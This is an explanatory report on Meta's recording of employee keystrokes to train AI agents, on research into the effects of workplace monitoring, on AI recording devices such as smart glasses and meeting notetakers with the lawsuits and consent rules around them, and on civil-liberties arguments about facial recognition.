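Meta wanted AI agents that could carry out office tasks on their own. Reuters' *Meta to capture employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026) describes internal memos saying that the company's models struggled with simple actions such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. Web pages offer many finished documents to train on but few records of the clicks that produced them. Recordings of people at work can provide those records, because they pair what was on the screen with what the person did next. According to DIGIT, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg,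 told staff in May that AI models "learn from watching really smart people do things", and that Meta's employees were on average more intelligent than the contractors it could hire for such tasks.

Meta said it would use the data only to train models, not to assess performance, and had safeguards for sensitive content. Employees were still worried, partly because the approved applications included Gmail. When one asked how to opt out, the technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, replied, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop." Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* also notes that Meta confirmed the same week that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. Staff therefore had reason to fear that they were training their replacements.

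By late May the programme looked larger than Meta had first described. Paul and Sterling, reporting for Reuters, found that it drew data from more than 200 apps and websites. Some employees complained that it used up a month's home internet allowance within days. It also captured emails and direct messages that colleagues abroad sent to American staff, although Meta had said the tool would affect only employees in the United States.

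One employee analysed the tool's log files with the help of Anthropic's AI model Claude. She concluded that the tool also recorded code changes, web addresses and anything people copied and pasted, and stored this data unencrypted. Others replicated her analysis. Meta called her conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but would not answer questions about the details, and her post later disappeared from the company's internal site.

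In early June Meta let employees pause the collection for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption. By then more than 1,500 people had signed a petition against the programme, according to *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026). The petition eventually gathered more than 1,800 signatures. The pause gave limited protection because an employee had to remember to use it before she opened her immigration papers or typed a card number, and a colleague in Paris writing to her could not use it at all.

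On 18 June Meta discovered that employees across the company could access data from the programme. The exposed data included private conversations. Outlook Business reports that a first fix failed, and Meta suspended the collection on 22 June. Meta's assurances had mostly been about how it would use the data, and did nothing to control who could open the files.

In July, 26 employees sued Meta over its layoffs. They allege that the company used AI to choose whom to dismiss and disproportionately picked people on medical, parental or family leave, according to CBS News' *26 Meta workers sue over alleged AI-aided layoffs* (2026). The Irish Times' *Meta employees who sought leave were tagged by AI for mass lay-offs* (2026) reports that the suit also describes the use of keystroke and activity data. If that data came from MCI, Meta would have broken its promise not to use MCI data to assess performance.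 However, these are allegations, and the data could have come from other activity logs that large companies keep.

In mid-September the programme was still suspended but not cancelled, and Meta indicated that participation would be optional if it returned, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). This weakens the case for having made it compulsory, since Meta apparently thinks volunteers could supply useful data. Meta has not said what it did with the existing recordings or whether it trained any model on them.

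## Does monitoring improve work, and what does it do to workers?

Employers give five main reasons for monitoring: it makes people work harder, deters theft, prevents accidents, protects data and makes evaluation fairer. The first is the most prominent, but little evidence supports it. There is stronger evidence that monitoring reduces theft and dangerous driving, though those results also depend on the details of the job.

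### Do monitored people work harder?

Cornelius König, a psychologist at Saarland University in Germany, reviewed the research in *Electronic Monitoring at Work* (2024), published in the 2025 volume of the Annual Review of Organizational Psychology and Organizational Behavior. He concluded that monitoring has a roughly neutral effect on performance and is associated with slightly more strain and slightly worse attitudes to the job. He told Scientific American that monitoring "isn't going to matter as much as employers assume" (*Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity*).

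*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. It combined 70 independent samples. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and zero means that two things don't tend to rise or fall together.

| Outcome | Samples | Correlation with monitoring (95% interval) | Laboratory studies | Field studies |
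| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Performance | 32 | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) | −0.03 | 0.04 |
| Job satisfaction | 16 | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) | −0.10 | −0.13 |
| Stress | 34 | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Misbehaviour, such as loafing online | 11 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) | Too few | Not separated |

These are small numbers. Suppose an employer monitors half its workers, and stress follows a bell curve. With a correlation of 0.11, a randomly chosen monitored worker would be more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 56 per cent of the time, rather than the 50 per cent expected if monitoring made no difference.

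The true correlation between monitoring and performance also varies a lot around the average. Siegel and colleagues' estimate of that variation implies a range of roughly −0.2 to 0.2 across studies, so monitoring may help in some workplaces and do damage in others. König suggests that opposite effects may also cancel out, for example if the same worker tries harder but resents being watched.

The link between monitoring and stress comes from field studies, nearly all of which measured or compared monitoring that was already in place. Such correlations cannot show that monitoring causes stress. Call centres, for example, monitor heavily, but they may be stressful for other reasons, such as angry customers. Laboratory studies mostly avoid this problem because almost all of them are experiments, and they found no link with stress.

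Siegel and colleagues think the laboratory studies underestimate the effect. This is plausible, since in one of them undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, and their livelihoods didn't depend on the task. But the numbers would look much the same if employers monitored stressful jobs more.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) gives some support to the causal explanation. It looked only at studies with an unmonitored comparison group and found a correlation of 0.19 between monitoring and stress across 21 samples, with fairly consistent results. This early version of the work also found a correlation of 0.11 between monitoring and performance on the main task. The final version, from 2022, covered more than 23,000 people and found no correlation between monitoring and performance, according to Scientific American.

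Half of the studies in Siegel and colleagues' analysis date from 2009 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about software that reads every screen and transcribes every call. Such software could be better than older monitoring at spotting good work, or more unpleasant to work under.

### Trials in real jobs

*The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance* (Kala and Lyons, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 434 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work. The researchers divided the freelancers, who were already working under surveillance software, into high and low performers. They then varied whether the freelancers had to keep using the software and whether the message about this decision linked it to their performance.

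On average, surveillance made no significant difference to performance, but unexplained decisions about who had to keep the monitoring software did. Clark, in *Digital Monitoring is No Substitute for Engaged Management for Remote Work Success*, reports that low performers who had to keep the software without being told why were about 17 per cent less productive than those who could turn it off. High performers who were allowed to turn it off without being told why were also 17 per cent less productive than those who had to keep it.

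In the second result, the drop among high performers seems to have had more to do with the lack of an explanation than with the removal of monitoring. There was no such drop among high performers who were told that they had earned the freedom through their good work.

Some other studies found gains. In an experiment in Kenya, Jensen, Lyons and colleagues (2020), in *Conspicuous Monitoring and Remote Work*, made monitoring more obvious to remote workers without changing their pay or the monitoring technology. The workers then did better on parts of the task that their pay did not directly reward. *The Invisible Eye*, a field study, found that call quality was better when assessments were closer together. Zhang, Sun and Jin (2025), in *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees’ Job Performance*, surveyed 223 employees in China at two points in time and linked monitoring to better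 performance. The Kenyan result is the most convincing because it comes from an experiment. In the other two studies, well-run teams might have had both more monitoring and better work.

### Theft in restaurants

*Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) studied 392 American restaurants that adopted a program called Restaurant Guard. The program looked for theft by waiters, such as pocketing a customer's cash and then cancelling the sale in the restaurant's computer, and sent managers a weekly report of the most blatant cases. The installation team's schedule determined when each restaurant got the program, so the researchers could compare restaurants that had it with those still waiting for it.

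Detected theft fell by 22 per cent, or $24 a week per restaurant, and the effect grew over the first three months. Revenue rose by $2,975 a week, about 7 per cent, which is more than 120 times the fall in detected theft. Some of the difference may be theft that the program never caught, but Pierce and colleagues think the waiters also worked harder. Waiters earned much of their income from tips, so those who stopped stealing could make up the money by selling more drinks and giving better service. Tips also rose slightly as a share of the bill, which suggests that service improved.

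Most of the improvement came from individual waiters changing their behavior. Waiters with a record of theft were more likely to leave once the program was in place, but they rarely left soon after a report about them, so they probably resigned rather than being fired.

In Siegel and colleagues' analysis, monitoring was associated with slightly more misbehaviour, so Restaurant Guard's success doesn't show that monitoring generally makes workers more honest. This may be because workers retaliate against an employer that seems to distrust them, or because employers install monitoring where people already misbehave. Restaurant Guard had the advantage of looking only for obvious theft, so honest waiters had little to fear from it, whereas an activity score can penalise someone for reading.

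### Drivers, cameras and logbooks

In *Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors*, Bell, Taylor and colleagues (2017) put monitoring devices in 315 vehicles at two companies and collected data for about two years. They compared warning lights in the cab with coaching, in which supervisors used videos of the driver's behaviour. NIOSH, the US government's workplace safety research institute, concludes that these devices can reduce risky driving when supervisors coach drivers with the videos. However, NIOSH still asks whether drivers who brake hard more often also have more crashes, so less risky driving may not mean fewer crashes.

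Monitoring without coaching worked less well for American truck drivers. A federal rule required them to log their driving hours on electronic devices, and the government expected this to prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year. *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*, from the University of Arkansas, describes a study by Scott, Balthrop and Miller, who found that drivers complied with the limits on hours much more often. But crashes may have increased, because many drivers sped to cover more miles in the time they had. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that accidents rose by 9 per cent at companies with two to 20 trucks.

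The waiters and the truck drivers had both lost a source of income and looked for another. Waiters could make up the loss by selling more, which was good for the restaurant, but drivers who earned more by covering more miles could make it up by speeding. An employer who wants to monitor one behaviour should therefore first work out what people will do instead.

Detecting fatigue is another promising use. Scientific American reports that an Australian mining company cut fatigue-related accidents to almost zero with the help of headbands that track brainwaves. Accidents may have fallen partly for other reasons, so this is much weaker evidence than a trial.

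### Security and fairness

The argument that monitoring protects data relies mostly on reasoning rather than measurement. Logs can reveal that a password has been stolen, but most companies have too few serious breaches to measure whether monitoring prevents them. Monitoring also creates more data that companies must protect. At Meta, staff across the company could open recordings of their colleagues.

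Research on fairness mostly measures whether people feel that their employer treats them fairly. An early version of Ravid and colleagues' paper found almost no link between monitoring and perceived fairness (−0.04, from ten samples). This gives little support to the old hope that a machine would be fairer than a highhanded supervisor. But it doesn't show whether the evaluations were accurate, and a worker can resent an accurate one. *Algorithmic surveillance and workers’ compliance* (van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden, 2025) surveyed Europeans who do paid tasks online and found that algorithmic surveillance undermined their trust and sense of fairness, especially when it took their behaviour out of context.

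### Is it worse when software is watching?

*Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four experiments on whether people react differently to being monitored by software than by a person.

In the first study, 107 people recalled one experience of being monitored by AI and one of being monitored by a person. They remembered feeling less autonomy under AI monitoring (2.81 versus 3.32 on a seven-point scale) and a stronger wish to resist it, for example by gaming the system.

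In the second study, 157 students met on Zoom to brainstorm ideas for a theme park. Half of them believed that an AI was monitoring them, although the "AI Technology Feed" in their meeting was a Zoom account the researchers created. The others had a human research assistant. After three minutes, every group heard that it wasn't producing enough ideas. The students then worked alone for five minutes. Those under the supposed AI came up with 6.1 ideas on average, compared with 8.4 for the others. In the AI group, 31 per cent criticised the surveillance, compared with 7 per cent of the others.

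The human assistant had delivered the message in person, which might explain some of the difference. In the third experiment, with 117 people, both watchers therefore appeared only as a name on the screen and sent the message in writing. The gap in output shrank but remained, with people averaging 6.2 ideas under the supposed AI and 7.7 under the human. The AI group again felt less autonomy, though this did not statistically explain their lower output. Schlund and Zitek treat the lower output as a form of resistance, but the students may just have been distracted or discouraged.

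One student, who said she had been trying to write a lot, complained that the AI "wasn't that accurate." The human assistants gave the same scripted criticism, regardless of what the group had produced, but got far fewer complaints. People seem to forgive mistakes more easily when they come from a person than from software.

In the fourth experiment, 814 people imagined working in a call centre where either an algorithm or a person analysed some of their calls.

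| Purpose of the analysis | Autonomy, algorithm | Autonomy, person | Intention to quit, algorithm | Intention to quit, person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To evaluate performance | 2.49 | 2.85 | 5.20 | 4.92 |
| To help the worker develop | 3.18 | 3.03 | 4.34 | 4.55 |

The purpose of the monitoring mattered more than whether a person or an algorithm did it. When the analysis was meant to help workers develop, those monitored by the algorithm did not feel significantly less autonomy than those monitored by a person. However, participants were only saying what they would do in an imaginary job, and people who say they would quit often stay. The two Zoom experiments also had no unmonitored group, so they don't show whether either kind of surveillance was worse than none. Real workers might get used to the software, or come to dislike it more after a few unfair warnings.

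### Stress, pace and injuries

In a 2024 survey of more than 3,500 Canadian workers, those who thought their employer was monitoring them reported more pressure and stress, and less autonomy and privacy, according to Scientific American. The survey shows how common these feelings are, but anxious or unhappy workers may also be more likely to notice or suspect monitoring.

In warehouses, the greatest worry is that scanners push people to work at a pace that injures them. *The Injury-Productivity Trade-off* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate's labour committee, said that Amazon's researchers had found a link between faster work and injuries. Amazon rejects this, saying a later internal review found the analysis was wrong. Three current or former Amazon delivery drivers in Colorado sued in 2023, alleging excessive AI-assisted surveillance and quotas that made it hard to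 take necessary breaks. Amazon responded that the drivers worked for its contractors.

If the link between pace and injuries is real, the physical harm comes from the quota, and monitoring contributes by letting managers enforce it minute by minute. But an employer could use the same scanner records to find people working dangerously fast and give them a break.

In 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's agency for work, published a much larger estimate of more than 840,000 deaths a year from health conditions linked to psychosocial risks at work, according to UN News' *Long hours, stress and harassment are causing hundreds of thousands of early deaths* (2026). These risks come from how employers design and manage jobs and how people at work treat each other.

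The International Labour Organization (ILO) links over 840,000 deaths a year worldwide to psychosocial risks at work. index.vn's *ILO report links over 840,000 global deaths annually to work-related psychosocial risks* lists the five risks behind the estimate: high demands combined with little control, effort that goes unrewarded, job insecurity, long hours, and bullying or harassment. Electronic monitoring is not among them, so the total is not a count of deaths caused by surveillance. According to AIHA (2026), an American association of workplace health specialists, the ILO does say that digitalisation and AI contribute to higher psychosocial risks. Monitoring could raise these risks by enforcing a faster pace or leaving workers less control over how they do a task, which is a good reason to study its effects on health.

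### What changes the result

The purpose of monitoring seems to matter, but the evidence is mixed. In an early version of Ravid and colleagues' paper, monitoring for safety or administrative reasons was associated with slightly better performance (0.16), and monitoring with no stated purpose with slightly worse performance (−0.07). Siegel and colleagues found no clear difference by purpose. Neither team could say whether monitoring meant to help workers develop is less stressful, because there were too few studies on the question.

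Ravid's final analysis found that workers who clearly understood how their employer monitored them and how it would use the data felt more fairly treated and more satisfied. But monitoring of every type still tended to increase stress.

There is less evidence on giving workers a say. Ravid and colleagues left workers' control over monitoring out of their main comparison because they could not reliably judge how much control people had. Wolff and Niessen looked at who can see the data, asking 886 people about imagined workplaces. People felt more anxious about evaluation and found monitoring less acceptable when managers had access, according to *Article published* (2025), a notice from the researchers' German university, FAU. An employer could therefore let workers see their own detailed records and give managers only team totals.

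Siegel and colleagues found that monitoring was more closely tied to stress and low job satisfaction when the system gave workers feedback, even though feedback is usually supposed to make monitoring more helpful. With feedback, monitoring had a correlation of 0.27 with stress and −0.31 with job satisfaction, compared with −0.02 and −0.10 without it. This is compatible with the good results from coaching drivers, because a supervisor who watches a video with a driver can ask why he braked, whereas a driver who gets an automatic score may just see all day that he is falling behind. Performance targets also went with lower satisfaction among monitored workers (−0.25, compared with −0.08 without targets), and the correlation between monitoring and performance was close to zero either way.

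## What happens when people record each other with AI devices?

Millions of people now have smart glasses, clip-on recorders or meeting note-taking software that can record other people and send the recording to an AI company. The user has usually accepted the company's terms, but the other people usually haven't, and they may not know they were recorded.

Smart glasses have a camera and microphones built into the frame. Meta makes the most popular ones, under the Ray-Ban and Oakley brands. Human Resources Director's *New Meta smart glasses class action gives employers a reason* (2026) reports that sales reached about 7 million pairs in 2025, up from about 2 million in the previous two years combined.

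### What the devices capture and where it goes

A wearer of Meta's glasses starts recording by pressing a button on the arm or saying "Hey Meta, take a photo or video" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses*). According to Meta (2026), photos and videos in her own gallery stay on the glasses until she imports them to her phone, and nobody else sees them unless she shares them. If she shares a picture with Meta's AI assistant to ask about it, contractors may review it to improve the product, after a filter meant to remove identifying details. People in her pictures cannot tell whether the images stay in her gallery or go to the assistant.

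Wearable recorders capture only sound. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) warns employers about recorders that look like tie clips or credit cards. A phone app typically sends the sound to a company's servers, which return a transcript and a summary. Some recorders start when the wearer presses a button, while others, such as the Bee wristband that Amazon bought in 2025, can listen all day.

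AI meeting assistants transcribe video calls. Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, compares three that people have sued:

| Assistant | How it captures the call | How the others might notice | Main complaint in court |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Otter | A software "bot" joins the meeting | They can see the bot | It records people who never agreed, and trains AI on what they said |
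| Fireflies | An assistant that announces itself | They can see the announcement | It makes voiceprints of people who never agreed |
| Granola | It takes the sound from the user's own microphone and computer | A chat message or video watermark, if the user has turned one on | It is invisible by design |

Otter can also spread through a company. Once an employee gives it access to her calendar, it joins all her meetings, including ones she has declined, and emails notes to the people who attended. Some of them then sign up as well.

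### The recording light

Meta's glasses have a white light on the front that is meant to alert bystanders to recording. It blinks briefly for a photo and continuously during a video, and the wearer cannot switch it off. Meta points out that phones have no such light, but someone filming with a phone usually has to hold it up.

Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that some people don't know what the blinking light means or can't see it well in daylight, and that some wearers have found ways to disable it. The light also doesn't alert bystanders who are blind or looking the other way.

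Meta has mostly worked on preventing people from tampering with the recording light. Its second-generation glasses already would not record when something covered the light. On 7 July 2026, PPC Land reports, the company announced that the camera would also shut off if the glasses detected that someone had damaged the light. A later update stops a video if the wearer covers the light partway through, according to Outlook Business, and Meta has started a campaign to teach the public what the light means. These changes are improvements, but a bystander who sees and understands the light still learns only that the camera is on, and cannot find out who will see the footage.

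Meta may also leave the light off in a future product. In the week of the July announcement, the Financial Times reported that Meta was testing "super-sensing" glasses, which would record sound continuously and take a photo every few seconds so that the wearer could later ask the AI what she had seen or heard. Executives had discussed leaving the light off during this recording. The plans could change, and Meta does not comment on prototypes.

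In the reported design, Meta would not store the raw sound and pictures, and the wearer could not open them. That would prevent some abuses, such as posting a humiliating clip online. But the glasses would still take a photo every five seconds, or 8,640 in a 12-hour day. Deleting the original sound would also do little to reassure a colleague who complained about the boss at lunch if the wearer could still ask the glasses what the colleague said.

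### Putting names to faces

In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, showed that a wearer could identify strangers with ordinary Ray-Ban Meta glasses. They streamed video from the glasses to a computer, where a program ran the faces through a public face search engine and used a language model to extract names from the results. The program could then look up home addresses and phone numbers. The students did not release it, but they built it from services that anyone could use.

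Meta was working on its own facial recognition feature for smart glasses, called Name Tag. The New York Times reported on an internal memo about it in February 2026. Engineers had considered one version that would recognise only people already connected to the wearer on Meta's platforms, and another that would recognise more people, according to PetaPixel's *Meta Removes Facial Recognition Code from Ray-Ban Smart Glasses App* (2026). EPIC (2026), an American privacy group, asked federal and state regulators to stop the feature before its release.

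In June, WIRED found that the companion app for Meta's smart glasses, which was on more than 50 million phones, already contained much of the facial recognition system, though it was unused. The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* describes three AI models that would detect a face, crop it and turn it into a template to compare with a database on the phone. The app would also have stored the faces it failed to recognise.

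Even the narrower version, which recognises only the wearer's friends, has to scan everyone, as a police camera with a watchlist does. People generally don't mind if their friends recognise them, but the software has to make a template of each passer-by's face to check whether that person is a friend.

Meta removed nearly all the code the day after WIRED's report. Andy Stone, its vice-president of communications, had first said that "the feature does not exist" and then called it "purely exploratory". The first statement was true only in the sense that no wearer could use the feature. The second may be accurate, because companies build many things they never release. Meta could still put the code back.

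### The lawsuits over Meta's glasses

In February 2026 two Swedish newspapers, Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, published interviews with workers at Sama, a Nairobi company that labelled footage from smart glasses for Meta. Dupré (2026) quotes one of them in *Meta Hit With Sweeping New Claims*: "In some videos you can see someone going to the toilet, or getting undressed." Another described a man who left his glasses on a bedside table, where they filmed his wife changing.

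Buyers of Meta's smart glasses sued the company in a federal court in California in March, alleging that it had advertised the glasses as "designed for privacy" while sending recordings to contractors. An amended complaint on 31 August added bystanders who never bought or wore the glasses. The case now has more than 70 named plaintiffs, and the defendants include Luxottica of America, part of the group that makes the frames with Meta. The 230-page complaint combines wiretapping and product-defect claims, according to Sellers (2026), in *New Meta smart glasses class action could test where privacy claims land*.

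The bystanders argue that even someone who notices the glasses and agrees to be recorded has not agreed to let strangers overseas review the recording, because Meta never told bystanders about the review. Meta replied, "We disagree with these allegations and will fight them" (Hong, 2026, *‘Feeding the beast’*). It has also said that reviewing data from AI assistants is common in the industry, and that it filters out identifying details and blurs faces.

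No court has tested these claims. Meta defends having contractors review some material, so the review itself is hardly in dispute. The two sides disagree about whether Meta disclosed it properly and whether the filters worked. Some workers said they could see identifiable faces. The plaintiffs also allege that the glasses sometimes record by accident, and one says his switch on by mistake about twice a day. If he is right, even the wearer may not have consented to some recordings.

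In the lawsuit over Meta's glasses, bystanders may have a harder case than buyers. The News International's *Meta glasses lawsuit now covers people who never wore them* (2026) notes that courts have been cautious about privacy claims from people who never used the product. Bystanders also have fewer ways to protect themselves, since a buyer can at least read the terms and return the glasses.

A separate proposed class action from September accuses Meta of using millions of Facebook and Instagram photos without consent to develop AI for the glasses, according to The News International's *Meta sued in class-action lawsuit over using Facebook, Instagram photos* (2026).

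### Who has to agree to a recording?

Most American laws on recording conversations follow one of two rules. Under a one-party rule, a recording is lawful if at least one person in the conversation consents, and that can be the person recording. Under an all-party rule, everyone has to consent. Federal law and New York law follow the one-party rule, while California requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation.

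Suppose Ruth, a manager in New York, records a video call with Omar, a freelance designer in Los Angeles, using an AI assistant that he can't see. Her consent is enough under federal and New York law, but California law also requires Omar's.

California's Supreme Court faced a similar conflict in *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), where a brokerage's staff in Georgia, a one-party state, had recorded calls with clients in California. The court applied California's rule but did not make the firm pay damages for past recordings. A court in another state might decide differently, so it is safest for Ruth to tell Omar about the assistant and ask for his consent.

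The assistant also brings a company into the conversation. If Otter is just Ruth's tool, like a tape recorder on her desk, the only question is whether she and Omar agreed to the recording. But if Otter is more like a stranger listening on the line, it may need separate consent. Some California judges have asked whether the company acts purely as an extension of its customer, and others have asked whether it is capable of using the conversation for its own purposes, as most AI companies are. A federal judge applied this capability test in a case about software that takes pizza orders by phone, as Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025) explains.

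### The cases against meeting assistants

The Otter case combines four lawsuits from 2025. According to UC Today, none of the plaintiffs was an Otter customer. They allege that Otter recorded them without their consent and used the recordings to train its AI. Otter's privacy policy leaves customers to get consent from "co-workers, friends or other third parties". ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026) sets out the plaintiffs' argument that this duty is neither obvious nor prominent. Otter replies that it only provides a service at the account holder's direction.

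In August 2026 Judge Eumi Lee let the main claims against Otter.ai go ahead under federal wiretap law, California's privacy act and Illinois's biometric data law. She dismissed the computer-hacking claims and some narrower privacy claims, but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them (MLex, *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed*, 2026).

Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) accurately describes the ruling as allowing the plaintiffs to proceed with their argument that Otter was an eavesdropper. They still have to prove it, because at this stage a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they could amount to a violation. Clifford Chance overstates the ruling by describing it as a holding that Otter was a third-party eavesdropper.

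Granola, which was sued in July 2026, has a weaker claim that people were given notice, because it advertises that others won't know it is there. It says it does not save audio, but on some plans it uses anonymised meeting data to improve its AI unless the customer opts out, which people without an account can't do.

The federal claim against Granola may still fail because the user consented. The plaintiff relies on an exception to the consent defense for recordings made to commit a crime or civil wrong. Barnes & Thornburg point out that the federal appeals court for the western states requires a purpose beyond the recording itself, and here the alleged wrong is essentially the recording. If the federal claim fails, the case would rest mostly on California law, but the named plaintiff lives in Florida.

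Plaintiffs also have to show that they suffered harm. In July 2026 a judge dismissed a suit over Google's Gemini AI in Gmail, Chat and Meet because the plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that Gemini had accessed. According to *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026), they have since amended their complaint.

### Bans and workplace rules

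Some institutions have banned recording devices without waiting for the courts to settle questions of consent. New York banned recording eyewear in all 1,240 of its state courts, starting 20 July 2026. *Smart glasses privacy reckoning* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the ban covers any glasses or headgear that can record sound or video, including prescription frames, and applies to lawyers and court staff as well as visitors. People who arrive wearing them must hand them to court officers. A ban on the device is much easier to enforce than a ban on recording, because an officer can see the glasses but might not notice that they are recording. The ban is hardest on people who need their lenses to see and have not brought another pair.

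In August, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement barred its employees from wearing Meta's glasses in federal workspaces because the devices might capture sensitive information. Its agents photograph people in the street with their own face recognition app.

Corporate lawyers have begun removing AI notetakers before meetings start, according to PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026). Clifford Chance thinks employers can keep the tools if they approve specific products, restrict them in sensitive discussions, turn off automatic sharing and check the transcripts for mistakes. Barnes & Thornburg says administrators should block unapproved assistants early, because revoking Otter's access does not delete what it has already collected.

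Employers could also allow only glasses without a camera, which Meta began selling in the autumn of 2026. TechSpot's *Meta's new smart glasses skip the cameras, and the privacy backlash* (2026) reports that the new glasses handle phone calls, so they still have a microphone. Allowing only these glasses would therefore protect privacy better in a changing room than in a confidential meeting.

### Who benefits

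The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, advises people to think twice before buying Meta's glasses (Klosowski (2026), in *Think Twice Before Buying or Using Meta’s Ray-Bans*). The balance of benefits and risks may be quite different for blind people. Meta advertises "hands-free accessibility", and a blind woman with a cane in one hand and a shopping bag in the other can ask the glasses to read a bus number or a label. The glasses also work with Be My Eyes, a service in which sighted volunteers describe what a blind person's camera shows.

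A deaf employee may depend on live captions to follow a meeting, so a ban on all transcription would exclude her. She can follow the meeting without the software company keeping the transcript for years or training AI on it, so an employer could allow live captions while forbidding both.

Recordings can also help people with little power prove what happened to them. In February 2025 an American engineering firm dismissed Lindsay Waninger, a scientist, in a remote meeting. Fireflies, an AI notetaker, kept transcribing after she left the call and then sent her the transcript, in which someone hoped that her replacement would be "a relatively strapping young man". She sued for sex discrimination in August 2026, and the court has not yet ruled. Without the transcript she would probably never have learned of the remark, though her former colleagues presumably thought they were speaking in private.

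The argument is stronger for recording officials, who use public power and have less claim to privacy while doing so. A strict all-party consent rule could stop people from recording a police officer who is abusing them. In *ACLU v. Alvarez* (2012), a federal appeals court blocked prosecutors in Illinois from using such a law against the ACLU for openly recording police at work in public.

Smart glasses leave a witness's hands free while she films a police officer, and they are harder to knock away than a phone. But some of the features that protect bystanders work against her. The recording light shows the officer that she is filming, and because the video stays on the glasses until she transfers it to another device, an officer who takes them may also take the only copy.

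## What are the civil-liberties objections, and how are they answered?

More accurate software would answer some objections to surveillance, such as the risk that police will stop the wrong person. Others would remain even if the software never made a mistake, because they concern what the police or an employer may do to people who have done nothing wrong.

### Being seen and being identified

Big Brother Watch argues that facial recognition threatens people's ability to exist freely in public places. The argument assumes that people need some anonymity in public, since they may have good reasons to keep a visit to a clinic, a mosque or a divorce lawyer private. It also assumes that cameras that can identify anyone by their face take that anonymity away, including from people who never commit a crime.

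Defenders reply that anyone may already look at a stranger in the street, and a neighbour may recognise her. That is a good answer to someone who objects to being seen at all, but a neighbour's glance reveals much less than a searchable database.

In *Privacy in Context* (2010), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that privacy depends on whether information flows according to the norms of the setting in which people share it, not on whether it stays secret. She describes a flow by the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. If a patient tells her doctor that she drinks too much, and the doctor tells the patient's employer, the doctor violates her privacy because the same information has gone to a different recipient on different terms.

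Her questions also separate the neighbour from a camera network that records who goes where:

| | A neighbour sees a woman enter a clinic | A camera network identifies her there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who receives the information | One person | The operator, and anyone it shares data with |
| What kind of information | A familiar face at a door | A name, a place and a time |
| On what terms | A glance, soon forgotten | A record that people can search for as long as it exists |

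The reply about visibility treats the two columns as the same. British police say live facial recognition keeps no record of people who don't match, so the system as they describe it doesn't fit the right-hand column. The loss of anonymity is a stronger objection to number-plate networks and to searches of stored footage, which can reconstruct where someone has been.

If people get used to cameras that identify them, that flow of information becomes the norm, which is a problem for Nissenbaum's theory. She therefore adds a second step, which compares the new practice with the old one by how well each serves the purposes and values of the setting. A hospital that uses cameras to find a confused patient might pass. But people go to a street to shop, protest and meet lovers, and without a single purpose to judge by, the theory gives a less definite answer there than in a doctor's office.

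### Searching everyone to find a few

Big Brother Watch also appeals to the principle that people should not have to identify themselves to the police unless the police suspect them of something. Live facial recognition breaks that principle because it checks everyone who passes, without suspicion. Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe, goes further in its *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework*, arguing that live scanning inverts the presumption of innocence.

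The police answer that they delete non-matching faces at once. This matters more than campaigners usually admit. The system checks whether each face closely resembles anyone on the watchlist and does not identify people who don't match, so "mass identity check" is a slightly misleading name.

People would object if a police officer walked down the high street opening every bag, even if the officer immediately forgot what was inside. A scan is much less of a nuisance than a bag search, and the dispute is partly about whether a check that people barely notice can wrong them. Searching people without suspicion isn't always wrong, and most of us accept bag searches at airports, where the danger is grave and specific. But it needs a strong reason, and finding someone who missed a court date over shoplifting is a much weaker reason than finding a bomb.

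The police also say that an officer checks every alert before anyone approaches the person. That catches some mistakes, but people are bad at this task. Two psychologists, writing for the University of Reading, cite two standard tests in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with error rates of up to 32.5 per cent in one and 34 per cent in the other. These figures support their point that good software outperforms people, but they also make the officer's check less reassuring, especially since the software has already selected two faces that look alike.

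Statewatch's complaint about the presumption of innocence is strongest after a false alert. The presumption is mainly a rule about trials, and an alert is not a conviction. But after cameras in London wrongly flagged Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works against knife crime, he had to persuade officers that he was somebody else.

### Does surveillance deter protest?

Liberty, a British civil-liberties group, says the police should never use facial recognition at protests. Statewatch says police can keep footage of demonstrations for between 31 days and 50 years. The argument's premises are that some people will avoid lawful activities if they fear that the authorities will identify them, and that protests and political groups depend on people turning up. If both are true, surveillance can weaken protest even if the police never misuse the images.

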